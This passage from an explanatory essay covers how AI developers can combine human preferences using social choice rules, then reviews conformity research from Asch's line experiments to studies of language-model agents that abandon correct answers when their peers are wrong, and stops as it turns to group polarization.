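Suppose the five people at the hospital now discuss the walk-in clinic. One draft statement recommends closing it for the whole weekend of the move, and the other recommends keeping it open on Saturday at some extra cost. Each member scores both drafts from 1 (reject) to 7 (fully support). The first draft gets 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1. The second gets 6, 6, 5, 5 and 4, with the members in the same order.

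| Rule | First draft | Second draft | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 5.8 | 5.2 | First |
| Ranked vote (members who prefer it) | 4 | 1 | First |
| Median score | 7 | 5 | First |
| Product of the scores | 2,401 | 3,600 | Second |
| Lowest score | 1 | 4 | Second |
| Members who score it 4 or more | 4 | 5 | Second |

The first draft wins on the mean because four members gain six points in total, while the fifth loses only three. This is the reasoning of classical utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare. The lowest-score rule is a version of the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging arrangements by how the worst-off person fares, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. Multiplying the scores is a compromise between the two, because one very low score sharply lowers the product. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment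 From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe it as a way to favour broad approval over results that please one group at another's expense.

Protecting the least satisfied member can leave everyone else much worse off. If one draft scored 7, 7, 7, 7 and 3 and another scored 4 from everybody, the lowest-score rule would choose the second, taking three points from each of four people to give the fifth one point. A milder rule adds up the square roots of the scores, which gives low scores extra weight. In the clinic example, the first draft still wins under this rule, by 11.6 to 11.4. With fourth roots, which give low scores even more weight, the second draft wins by 7.54 to 7.51. A group that agrees to give the minority extra weight therefore still has to decide how much, because the amount can change which draft wins.

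Members may also misreport their scores. By giving the second draft 7 instead of 4, the fifth member could raise its mean to 5.8 and force a tie. Under the lowest-score rule, any of the other four could force a tie by giving the second draft 1. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that members gain nothing by exaggerating under the median. Here, though, the median works against the fifth member, because the first draft has the higher median whatever the fifth member reports.

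For the allergy warnings, a voting rule should be judged by how often it gives the correct answer, not by how satisfied people are with it. If Condorcet's assumptions hold, with all members equally competent and both answers equally likely at the outset, majority voting is the rule most likely to be correct.

### When the group may give two answers

If the committee can publish both drafts, each member can point to the one they prefer, and their scores become 7, 7, 7, 7 and 4. But if someone adds a paraphrase of the first draft that gets the same scores as the original, the two drafts with the highest means are the first and its paraphrase, and the fifth member's score falls back to 1. To avoid this, the committee has to choose the pair by how each member scores the better of its two drafts. This is close to the idea behind generative social choice, where a language model writes the candidate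 statements.

Near-copies of an option can also change the result when only one option can win. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a dinner party prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Each floor gets 26% of the first choices, so the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. This matters for language models because they easily produce many versions of one answer.

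A model that answers the same question many times can also vary its answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same reply to a controversial question may be unfair, since any one reply leaves out something relevant. If a model gave the first draft's position four times in five and the second's one time in five, the minority's view would appear in proportion to its support. Halpern and colleagues describe a different method, the maximal lottery, which sets the probabilities so that no alternative beats it on average in majority comparisons. If one option beats every other by majority, this lottery always picks it, so here the model would always give the first draft's position.

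Publishing both drafts lets the hospital director learn of the objection, but the director must still decide whether to open the clinic on Saturday.

### What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

With three or more options, even standard voting methods can disagree completely. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
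| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under instant runoff, C has the fewest first choices and drops out, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Head-to-head votes form a circle, in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The ranked pairs method ignores the narrowest of these victories, A's over B, so B wins.

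The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings is free of such trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that a method might reasonably have to meet:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It produces a group ranking, possibly with ties but never with circles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
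- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

By Arrow's theorem, no method meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Most voting methods give up the last condition. So does the usual way of training models on human preferences, according to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), which shows that adding an irrelevant third option can reverse the order of the other two.

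The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, such as the committee's two drafts, so it doesn't mean that fair group decisions are impossible, though people sometimes read it that way. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method for choosing between two options that accepts any set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a changed vote break a tie. Whether to treat all voters alike is a separate question. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when some people have more at stake, weighting each vote by the voter's stake produces the greatest total benefit. A patient who can come only on Saturdays, for example, has more at stake in the clinic than most committee members.

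The theorem is also about rankings, and scores carry more information. Ordering options by their median grade meets all five conditions once they are restated for grades, and Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem does not cover this kind of voting. But grades avoid the problem only if people mean roughly the same thing by them. The fifth member's 1 might reflect real hardship or just harsh marking. The lowest-score rule assumes that one person's 1 is worse than another person's 4, and the mean assumes that a point gained by one person makes up for a point lost by another. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that if scores cannot be compared between people, the group still has Arrow's problem.

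Majority voting among an odd number of people gives a consistent ranking, with no cycles, if the options lie on a line and everyone likes options less the further they are from their favourite. Closing the clinic for two days, one day or not at all is an example of such a set of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings preferences closer to this pattern. Members can thus agree on what the choice is about without agreeing on the answer. The middle member's favourite wins, though, so members at either end of the line still lose.

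The theorem does have a modest implication, which is awkward for anyone who presents a model as trained on "human preferences". Somebody chose how to combine those preferences, and another defensible method could have given a different result.

### Making the rule explicit

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should therefore choose the counting rule deliberately. Ordinary preference training already combines people's judgements, but in a way that is hard to see and often flawed. Social choice theory offers decades of work on whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. Conitzer and colleagues expect a deliberate choice to make systems fairer, more factually accurate and more widely accepted.

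One of their proposals is to replace the single rater with a jury. Each juror ranks several outputs, the developers combine the rankings using a rule they have stated openly, and the reward model learns from the result. Another is to train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an output, simulate a representative sample of them, and apply the chosen rule to the predicted ratings. The first needs several raters for each comparison, whereas InstructGPT mostly used one. The second depends on how well the model predicts people's ratings, and a minority with few members in the data could lose out again at that step.

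The choice of rule also determines what developers need to ask people. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each person compares only one pair of outputs, developers cannot tell a population that hardly cares from one split between two strong, opposite preferences, since both produce a fifty-fifty result. A rule meant to favour broadly acceptable answers depends on that distinction. Under some mathematical assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to make it.

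*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists maximal lotteries and MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model for the group it serves worst, among the methods that make the counting rule more explicit, but cautions that some of this work is not yet settled practice. Social choice theory can show developers what is lost under each rule, but they, or someone with authority over them, still have to decide which loss is acceptable.

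### A model for each person

A model that talks to one person at a time may not need to combine preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, training favours directness, and the model suits the 40% badly. The problem grows as people differ in more ways. If people split 60 to 40 on three unrelated matters of taste, only about 22% are in the majority on all three. A model that adapted to each user could serve everyone else better without serving that 22% any worse.

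The main criticism of such a model is that it may only tell people what they already think. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what users read and reinforce their existing views. In the hospital, a fully personalised assistant might help the pharmacist argue against the schedule while helping each of the other four defend it. The pharmacist's objection would survive only in the pharmacist's own conversations and never reach the people it might have persuaded.

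Gârbacea accepts that this danger is real and proposes limits. Models would adapt freely in tone, length and technical level. On topics that involve values, they would adapt only with safeguards, such as exposing users to other viewpoints. Factual accuracy would be the same for everyone. Gârbacea replies that pooled training narrows opinion too, citing a 2026 study in which prolonged use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by nearly 70%.

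These limits make the proposal more convincing but narrower. It works best for matters of style, where one person's choice harms nobody else. Correct dissent falls under the part that must stay the same for everyone, so developers still need a way to decide whose answer is accurate. Public decisions are no easier to divide up, because the town cannot have a clinic that is open for some residents and closed for others. Conitzer and colleagues raise similar doubts about building separate AI systems for separate groups, since a national government may need a single system and systems with different goals might conflict.

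### What an outvoted rater is owed

The right way to count a rating also depends on why it counts at all. Coyne describes raters as evidence, as authorities, or as extensions of the designers. In the third role, they answer as the designers would if the designers had time to look at every case. Suppose ten raters judge whether a model's answer about a drug is harmful, and only one says it is.

If the raters are extensions of the designers, the lone rating matters only as a guess about the designers' opinion. Designers who find the answer harmless can discard the rating, and can drop the rater for disagreeing too often. They can also side with the one rater against the other nine. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the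 time.

When ratings are used to settle a fact, such as whether the stated dose is dangerous, each rating should count according to how likely the rater is to know. One pharmacist may outweigh nine people with no medical training. If the ratings are meant to show what the public finds offensive, the lone rater is not mistaken, and the designers should record that one in ten objected.

If the raters are authorities, they act as a small legislature, so they must be a random or representative sample of the population. Designers may not overrule the lone rater just because they disagree with that rater, but the other nine may still outvote him or her. Coyne notes that people often think majority decisions bind the losers, particularly when the losers have other chances to win. A group that loses every time has less reason to accept the result, and Coyne allows that its members' ratings might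 then deserve extra weight.

Coyne recommends choosing between these roles question by question, with separate training processes for matters such as factual accuracy, offensiveness and tone. How to weigh the results when they conflict remains unsolved. This account also shows a limit of the view that everything depends on the counting rule. Designers who want raters to represent the public may still select them for agreeing with the company, or write instructions so vague that some raters give their own opinion while others guess at company policy. A better counting rule cannot fix either mistake. For example, if a screening test has already removed the one rater in ten who disagrees, the other nine will be unanimous under any rule.

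## Do those who are right give way to a wrong majority?

A counting rule can protect an objection only if someone still holds it when the counting begins. Researchers cannot easily observe how often people in ordinary groups abandon a right answer under pressure, because nobody knows in advance who is right. Experimenters instead ask a question with an obvious answer and arrange for everyone except one person to get it wrong.

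### Asch's lines

Solomon Asch published the best-known experiments of this kind between 1951 and 1956. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the procedure. Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and took turns calling out which of three lines was the same length as a standard line. All but one were working for Asch. The real participant sat next to last, so he heard almost everyone else first. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, the others all gave the same wrong answer, choosing a line that was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short. They spoke firmly but, on Asch's instructions, did not argue, look at the participant or show surprise.

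Asch tested 123 students at three colleges. On the 12 comparisons where the rest of the group had been told to answer wrongly, the students gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time, while students who judged the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. Twenty-nine students (24%) never gave a wrong answer, six (5%) followed the majority all 12 times, and more than a quarter did so at least eight times. The average also depends partly on which lines Asch used, since 17% of the students gave a wrong answer on the first of these comparisons and 54% did on the fourth.

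*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports how often people gave wrong answers as the number of people opposing them changed. They did so 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Adding more opponents made little difference, and 15 had no more effect than three.

Participants made only a quarter as many errors when another person in the room gave the right answers. They liked this partner, but denied that the partner was why they answered independently. When Asch had the partner join the majority after six comparisons, errors rose to about the level of participants who never had a partner. Errors rose less if the partner instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment.

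The ally did not have to be right. When one person disagreed with the majority by choosing a line even further from the standard than the majority's, participants' errors fell to 9%. Nemeth argued that a mistaken minority can help by making people think more widely. Asch's result suggests that any open disagreement also makes it easier for the next person to disagree. The pharmacist might find it easier to raise the allergy warnings if a colleague had just complained, even wrongly, about the cost of the new system.

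### How often people held out

In Asch's experiments, 76% of participants gave way to the majority at least once and 95% held out at least once, so the results can be used to emphasise either conformity or independence. Asch pointed out that nearly two-thirds of the answers were right, and that what participants saw had influenced them more than the majority had. Many people still remember the experiments as proof that most of us will deny what we can see. In 1990, Ronald Friend and colleagues criticised textbooks for presenting work on independence as work on conformity.

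In 2006, Bert Hodges and Anne Geyer took this rereading further. They argued that participants were trying to tell the truth, take other people's reports seriously and stay on good terms with them. Someone who usually disagrees but sometimes goes along may be balancing these aims rather than losing their nerve. This plausibly describes the typical participant, who erred three times out of 12, but it is less convincing for those who went along eight times or more. Among the participants who yielded most, Asch found some who had quickly decided that they were wrong and the majority was right, and some who took the disagreement as a sign of a general deficiency in themselves that they had to hide.

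A group may still hear the objection it needs from someone who holds out only most of the time, if the same question comes up more than once. Asch's participants had 12 chances to disagree, but the pharmacist may have only one, at the meeting where the others approve the schedule.

### Public answers and private beliefs

Participants' public answers did not always match their beliefs. In Asch's interviews, some people said they had gone along with the majority even though they suspected that the others were following the first speaker like sheep or had fallen for an optical illusion. Some said they had not wanted to spoil his results. Others came to believe that the majority was right but kept reporting what they saw because they thought it was their duty.

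Psychologists call it compliance when people agree in public without changing their minds, and acceptance when they adopt the group's view as their own. They usually attribute compliance to normative influence and acceptance to informational influence. An experimenter can tell compliance from acceptance by letting participants hear the others' answers and then give their own in private.

*Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) reviews such comparisons. In one of Asch's experiments, participants gave wrong answers 43% of the time in public and 12.5% in private, compared with 1% for people who faced no pressure. Privacy therefore removed about 70% of the errors. In another experiment, it cut the error rate from 58% to 33%, a fall of a little over 40%. Deutsch and Gerard's partitions reduced errors by only 16%,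 perhaps because many of their students did not realise that their answers were anonymous.

These estimates differ too much to establish what share of conformity is mere compliance. They may also understate how often people accept the majority's answer as right. In the older experiments, the participant wrote an answer while everyone else spoke, which could have made the participant feel like an outsider and resist the group more than usual.

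Sowden and colleagues designed a task to avoid this problem. Each of 21 women sat with three confederates and rated the shade of a grey square on a scale from black to white. Sometimes all four spoke their ratings, and sometimes one typed while the others spoke, with all four taking turns typing. The continuous scale also let the researchers detect small shifts that Asch's choice of three lines could not show. They found compliance and acceptance in the same people, and more compliance with three confederates than with two. A secret ballot should therefore recover some, but not all, of the correct answers that people give up in public.

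### Replications, money and politics

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 studies from 17 countries that had used Asch's task. They found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and that conformity was higher in countries with more collectivist cultures. The 44 closest replications had an average error rate of 25%, below Asch's 37%. In a 2019 replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina, listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, 41% of participants never conformed, compared with 24% in Asch's sample.

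*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) recruited 210 people on the University of Bern campus and placed each of them among five confederates. On the six comparisons where the confederates answered wrongly, participants gave wrong answers 33% of the time, ranging from 10% to 47% by comparison. Another group earned one Swiss franc for every correct answer and had an error rate of 25%. The payment was small, so a larger one might reduce errors further.

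Rewards can make people less independent. The theatre tickets in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment did so, perhaps because a prize for the group gives members a reason not to let each other down. The payments in Bern, by contrast, rewarded each person separately. The difficulty of the task also seems to matter. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues (1996) in which a cash prize roughly halved conformity when the question was easy but increased it when the question was hard. People who badly want to be right may rely more on others when they cannot tell the answer for themselves. The experiment is weak evidence for this reversal, though, because it had only 90 participants across four conditions.

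Franzen and Mader also asked their participants five political questions, which extends the study to disagreements about values. For each question, the confederates all said yes in some sessions and all said no in others. When the confederates said trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants also said yes, compared with 29% when the confederates said no. The difference averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions.

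Franzen and Mader consider this 38-point gap strikingly close to the 33% error rate on the lines, but the two figures measure different things. People judging lines alone make almost no mistakes, so nearly all of the 33% is due to the group. The 38-point gap is between people whom the group pushed towards yes and people whom it pushed towards no. No participants answered the political questions without pressure, so the experiment cannot show how far either push moved them. If the pushes were equally strong, each moved about 19 people in 100. The questions were also general, and many students may have given them little thought. Because everyone answered aloud, the experiment cannot show whether anyone's political views changed or only what they were willing to say.

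### Models among wrong peers

Researchers have adapted Asch's design for language models, usually replacing the human peers with text attributed to other agents. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, each presented in five ways. In the first, the model answers alone. In the second, six other agents all give the right answer before the model replies, and in the third they all give the same wrong answer.

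The two remaining arrangements add a history of earlier questions. In the "trust" version, the other agents answer the earlier questions correctly and then all give a wrong answer to the final question. In the "doubt" version, they get the earlier questions wrong and the final one right. For each model, the table gives the share of its correct solo answers that became wrong in the group. All the models date from 2024.

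| Model | Peers wrong | Trust: peers wrong after being right | Doubt: peers right after being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 10% | 15% | 43% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 15% | 44% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2 (72B) | 29% | 31% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 40% | 28% | 66% |

Weng and colleagues call all of these figures conformity rates, but the last column measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when all six peers give the right one. A model that does this has gone against the majority, apparently because its peers were wrong before, so the high figures in that column are not evidence that models give way to a wrong majority. The "peers wrong" column is closest to Asch's experiment, and its average is 24%.

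The same models were also more likely to follow their peers when the peers were right. Qwen2 (72B) gave up 29% of its right answers when the peers were wrong, but corrected 56% of its mistakes when the peers were right. For Llama 3.1 (405B) the figures were 10% and 29%. The smallest Qwen2 model (7B) copied its peers almost every time, giving up 95% of its right answers and correcting 99% of its wrong ones.

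An ally did not always help. Weng and colleagues had one of the six peers give the right answer while the other five were wrong. In the trust version, this raised the error rate of Qwen2 (72B) from about 30% to 40%. This peer had answered the earlier questions wrongly, which probably made its answer less credible, whereas Asch's partner had been right from the start.

BenchForm's peers follow a script and give no reasons. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) instead had models debate each other in groups of three, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 (8B) and Mistral (7B). These were small models, already a year or more old. Each agent answered a question with its reasoning, then twice read the others' responses and revised its answer. The researchers compared the majority vote before and after the debate.

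Debate lowered accuracy on common-sense questions in all ten combinations of models tested. On a broad test of academic knowledge, it lowered accuracy in seven, with the largest drop, from 40% to 28%, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. Debate helped more often than it hurt only on school mathematics, where it raised accuracy in six of the ten. Some of these changes are too small to mean much. For example, the 0.8-point drop for three GPT-4o-mini agents on the common-sense questions is within the margin of error.

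Agents changed from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it, much like Asch's participants without an ally. Wynn and colleagues then told the models that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should try to maximise it. Changes from right to wrong did not become less common, and in many cases they became more common. The models received only an instruction, so this isn't a close parallel to paying students in Bern.

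### Changes that peers did not cause

Neither experiment shows how many agents would have changed their answers anyway. As Shu found with judges of computer code, models asked to look again often give a different answer even without seeing anyone else's. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam-style questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, the researchers asked each copy to reconsider three separate times from the same starting point, once alone, once after seeing the others' answers, and once after seeing their answers and reasoning.

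This gave 5,200 cases, one for each copy and question. In 37% of them, the agent changed its answer when reconsidering alone, which Hao and colleagues call reconsideration instability. Some of these changes were corrections, but others introduced errors. In 29% of the stable cases, where the agent kept its answer when alone, it switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers, which they call strict conformity. Other agents kept their answers after seeing only the peers' answers, but switched when they also saw the reasoning.

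| When the agent changed its answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Only after seeing peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after seeing their reasoning too | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Agents who saw their peers' answers changed their own 2,436 times, but in 55% of those cases the agent had also changed its answer in the first test, when it reconsidered alone. Without that test, a researcher would have attributed far too many of the changes to the peers. The wording of the request partly explains why agents changed their answers when alone. In a separate check on harder science questions, agents changed 9% of their answers when simply told to answer again and 17% when told to reconsider.

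In the table, 295 (20%) of the 1,466 agents that started with the right answer and kept it when alone switched to a peer's wrong answer. In nearly half of the stable cases where the agent started out wrong, no peer had the right answer. Where at least one peer did, 38% of the wrong agents switched to it. This comparison is unfair because right agents tended to have more peers on their side, but wrong agents still switched more often, at 33% against 24%, after Hao and colleagues adjusted for this.

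So among these agents, peer influence corrected mistakes more readily than it created them, whereas Wynn and colleagues found more harm than good. The studies' different starting points partly explain this. Hao and colleagues looked only at questions where the copies disagreed. Just 37% of first answers to those questions were right, so there were more wrong answers to correct than right ones to spoil. Wynn and colleagues also mixed models of unequal ability, so a model with a right answer often faced peers with wrong ones.

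A lone correct peer was not very persuasive. When Hao and colleagues constructed the peers' answers themselves, agents were right 6% of the time if all four peers were wrong and 14% if one was right. They were right 61% of the time with two correct peers and 89% with three. Unlike Trouche and colleagues' students, the agents did not reliably move towards the right answer when they read others' reasons. Among the agents that changed their answers only after reading their peers' reasoning, slightly more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

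Hao and colleagues found that an instruction encouraging independence did not detectably change models' overall accuracy. They gave it to the 20% of agents they predicted were most likely to adopt a peer's answer. In this group, switches from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points, but switches from wrong to right fell by 2.1. The largest fall was in switches from one wrong answer to another, which do not affect accuracy.

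When the researchers used an answer key to give the same kind of instruction only to agents that were right and at high risk of giving way, those agents' accuracy rose by about 15 points. It was therefore fairly easy to predict which agents would give way, but hard to tell whether they should. Protecting correct dissent requires some independent sign of who is right, which an instruction to resist pressure does not supply.

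Full discussion did not improve the group's decision either. On the disputed questions, individual agents were right 46% of the time after reading one another's reasoning, compared with 42% after reconsidering alone. But across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both cases. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion corrected the vote on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more text.

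GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and Hao and colleagues repeated parts of the work on two newer ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 12% of its answers when it reconsidered them alone, but Qwen3-Plus changed 74%, so newer models are not always steadier. In another test, the researchers gave each model a correct answer, presented as its own earlier choice, and then showed it a wrong answer from a single peer. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

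| What the peer offered | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong answer | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| The wrong answer with a plausible argument for it | 87% | 37% | 54% |

The comparison favors the newer models, because the researchers had picked questions on which GPT-4o seemed especially likely to be misled. Even so, a plausible false argument was more effective than a bare answer at misleading all three models. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, and the rates vary too much between models to reliably predict how those would behave.

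### Replaying human discussions

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) gave models the same puzzle and the same starting answers as people, which makes the two easier to compare. The human data came from 100 online groups that had discussed Wason's four-card puzzle in a text chat. For each participant, Shao set up a model agent, assigned it the participant's answer from before the discussion, and instructed it to reason from that answer and defend it. If the agents had chosen their own starting answers, they would have started with far more correct answers than the people did. During the discussion, the agents could speak or pass, and each then gave a final answer.

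Shao used DeepSeek-V4-Flash in an ordinary chat mode and in a reasoning mode that works through a problem before answering. The main measure was full consensus, meaning that every member ended with the same answer, right or wrong.

The human rate depends heavily on the counting method. It was 24% when silent members were counted by their last recorded choice, 52% among submitted answers, and 57% among people who had posted at least one message. About a fifth of the people never posted, while almost every agent did, so Shao relied mainly on the 45 groups in which every person had spoken. Of these, 51.1% reached full consensus. When agents replayed the same groups, 85.2% reached full consensus in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

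Shao tested how much of this agreement came from discussion by running all 100 groups again for a fixed number of messages, with the other agents' messages either visible or hidden. In a further run, Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle. This kept the logic the same but prevented models from recognising the famous version and recalling its answer.

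| Share of the 100 groups | Chat: all right | Chat: all agreed on a wrong answer | Reasoning: all right | Reasoning: all agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle, messages hidden | 26.3% | 4.7% | 91.0% | 0% |
| Original puzzle, messages visible | 55.0% | 32.0% | 88.3% | 11.7% |
| Reworded puzzle, messages visible | 36.7% | 43.3% | 24.7% | 74.0% |

In chat mode, most of the agreement depended on the agents seeing one another's messages. Discussion roughly doubled the share of groups that agreed on the right answer, but it made agreement on a wrong answer nearly seven times as common. In reasoning mode, agents working separately already agreed on the right answer in 91% of groups. Letting them talk brought every group to full consensus, but some groups now agreed on a wrong answer. On the strictest way of counting, all members ended with the right answer in 11% of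 the human groups and with the same wrong answer in 13%. Moshman and Geil's student groups did far better on the same kind of puzzle.

On the reworded puzzle, 74% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer, so consensus among such agents is a poor sign that they are right. But this result doesn't show that agents with the right answer gave way. All the agents in a group were copies of one model, so each might have made the same mistake alone, and Shao did not repeat the hidden-message test on this version. The experimenter also assigned each agent its starting answer, so an agent that dropped it was not abandoning a conclusion it had worked out for itself. Only 17% of reasoning-mode agents kept the assigned answer throughout, compared with 35% in chat mode.

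The evidence for the gap between people and models is stronger, but it also has limits. Shao chose the comparison of 45 groups after seeing the results, and those groups were smaller than average. The comparison planned in advance, which used all 100 groups, showed even larger gaps, but silent participants inflated them. Preventing the agents from stopping early made little difference. A second model, Qwen3-14B, also reached full consensus more often than people did, in 66% of the 100 groups against 24% when counted the same way, and most of the model's agreement was on wrong answers. All these results come from a single logic puzzle. The reworded version was also less natural, its wording may have suggested particular choices, and Shao ran most groups through it only once.

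A small trial on a question of values gave the opposite result. Shao used model agents to replay a classroom discussion in which 20 Japanese students, in five groups, debated the ethics of using AI in hiring. The agents held to their assigned opinions more firmly than the students had, and their views converged less. Five groups are too few to establish a pattern. But if the pattern is real, a researcher who used model agents in place of people would underestimate human dissent on puzzles with a right answer and overestimate it on ethical questions.

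## Does discussion make a group more extreme?

In Asch's experiments, one person faced a majority that had rehearsed its answers. Most real groups start out less divided. Their members lean the same way, some more strongly than others, and discussion tends to move the group further in that direction, an effect psychologists call group polarization. In politics, polarization usually means that two camps are moving apart, but group polarization can happen when everyone is on the same side.

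### From risk to attitudes

The finding goes back to Stoner's (1961) master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, which found that groups chose riskier courses of action than their members had chosen alone. This surprised people who thought of committees as cautious. Psychologists named the effect the risky shift. *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (Bem, Kogan and Wallach, 1962) took up the same question and described 12 everyday situations in which someone must choose between a safe course and a riskier one with a much better outcome if it succeeds.

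The term "risky shift" was too narrow. In 1971 Colin Fraser and colleagues asked people to recommend an action on a scale from 1 (risky) to 7 (cautious). Where people already leaned towards risk, discussion moved the average from 2.42 to 1.67. Where they leaned towards caution, discussion moved the average from 5.27 to 5.45, but that change was not statistically significant.

By then Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni (1969) had found the effect in questions that had nothing to do with risk. They asked French secondary-school students how far they agreed with statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans, on a scale from −3 to +3. The students answered alone, discussed each statement in small groups until everyone accepted a single answer, and then answered alone again. The average for de Gaulle rose from 0.90 before discussion to 1.18 in the groups' agreed answers, and the average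 for Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09. The shifts persisted in the students' final individual answers. Still, "more extreme" is a strong description of these shifts, which were less than half a point and left both averages closer to neutral than to the end of the scale.

Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude (1973), in *Group-Induced Extremization*, reviewed the early experiments and noticed that a group's average can become more extreme even if no member does. In their example, four people rate a statement from −5 to +5, and only the dissenter's rating changes, moving closer to the others'.

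| Member | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | +5 |
| B | +2 | +2 |
| C | +1 | +1 |
| D | −2 | 0 |
| Average | +1.5 | +2 |

Lamm and colleagues argued that much of the reported polarization came from minority members moving towards the majority because they heard more arguments for that side, felt pressure to agree, or both. If they were right, in many of these experiments researchers saw a minority view disappear and reported that the group had become more extreme.

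That cannot be the whole explanation, because individual members did become more extreme in a 1971 experiment by David Myers and George Bishop. They used only questions on which people already leaned clearly to one side, and they did not require the groups to agree. A year earlier, they had sorted people into groups by their racial attitudes before they talked. On a scale from −9 to +9, the more prejudiced groups moved from −1.10 to −3.01 and the less prejudiced from 2.94 to 3.41, so the gap between them grew by more than half.

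### Why groups move

EBSCO's *Group Polarization* lists two main explanations, which theorists use separately or together. One is that members hear more arguments for one side than for the other. Suppose three members of the hospital committee each know two reasons for closing the walk-in clinic over the weekend and one reason against, all of equal weight. Each therefore leans slightly towards closing. The reasons for closing differ from member to member, but all three know the same reason against. After they talk, each knows six reasons for closing and one against.

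Each member has responded sensibly to new information, and nobody has been bullied. If the six reasons for closing are sound and there is only one against, the committee is right to have become more confident. But the list depends on who was in the room. A patient who can come only on Saturdays might have added five more reasons against, leaving the committee evenly balanced. The example also implies that discussion should change little if all three members start with the same two reasons for closing, since none of them would learn anything.

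As expected, an average of 76% of the arguments in Myers and Bishop's 1971 experiment favoured the side that most people had preferred at the start. The shift was larger when the arguments were more lopsided.

The other explanation is social comparison. People like to think they hold the admired view at least as firmly as their peers do. When they discover that the others share it, they move a little further to keep up, even if they hear no new reason for it. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, the first explanation relies on informational influence and the second mainly on normative influence.

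The two explanations make opposite predictions about a group that contains two camps of similar size. The camps should move apart if people compare themselves with their own camp, but together if people respond to arguments, because each camp hears reasons it had not considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 students that set up such groups. The camps moved strongly towards each other. The usual polarization also appeared, but it was small by comparison. In a 1986 meta-analysis of the published tests, Daniel Isenberg similarly concluded that the two processes work together but that arguments tend to have larger effects.

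Neither explanation accounts for all the findings. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often people stated their own view and how often they heard other people's. Simply repeating a view made people hold it more strongly, especially in groups whose members reused each other's arguments. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. When jurors rated how severely to punish, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as group polarization would predict. But when they had to name a sum of money, the jury's award was systematically higher than the median of its members' awards before discussion. The researchers suggested that arguments for a larger award are more persuasive than arguments for a smaller one, so which way a group moves can depend on the question as well as on its members' initial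 leanings.

### Like-minded groups and mixed ones

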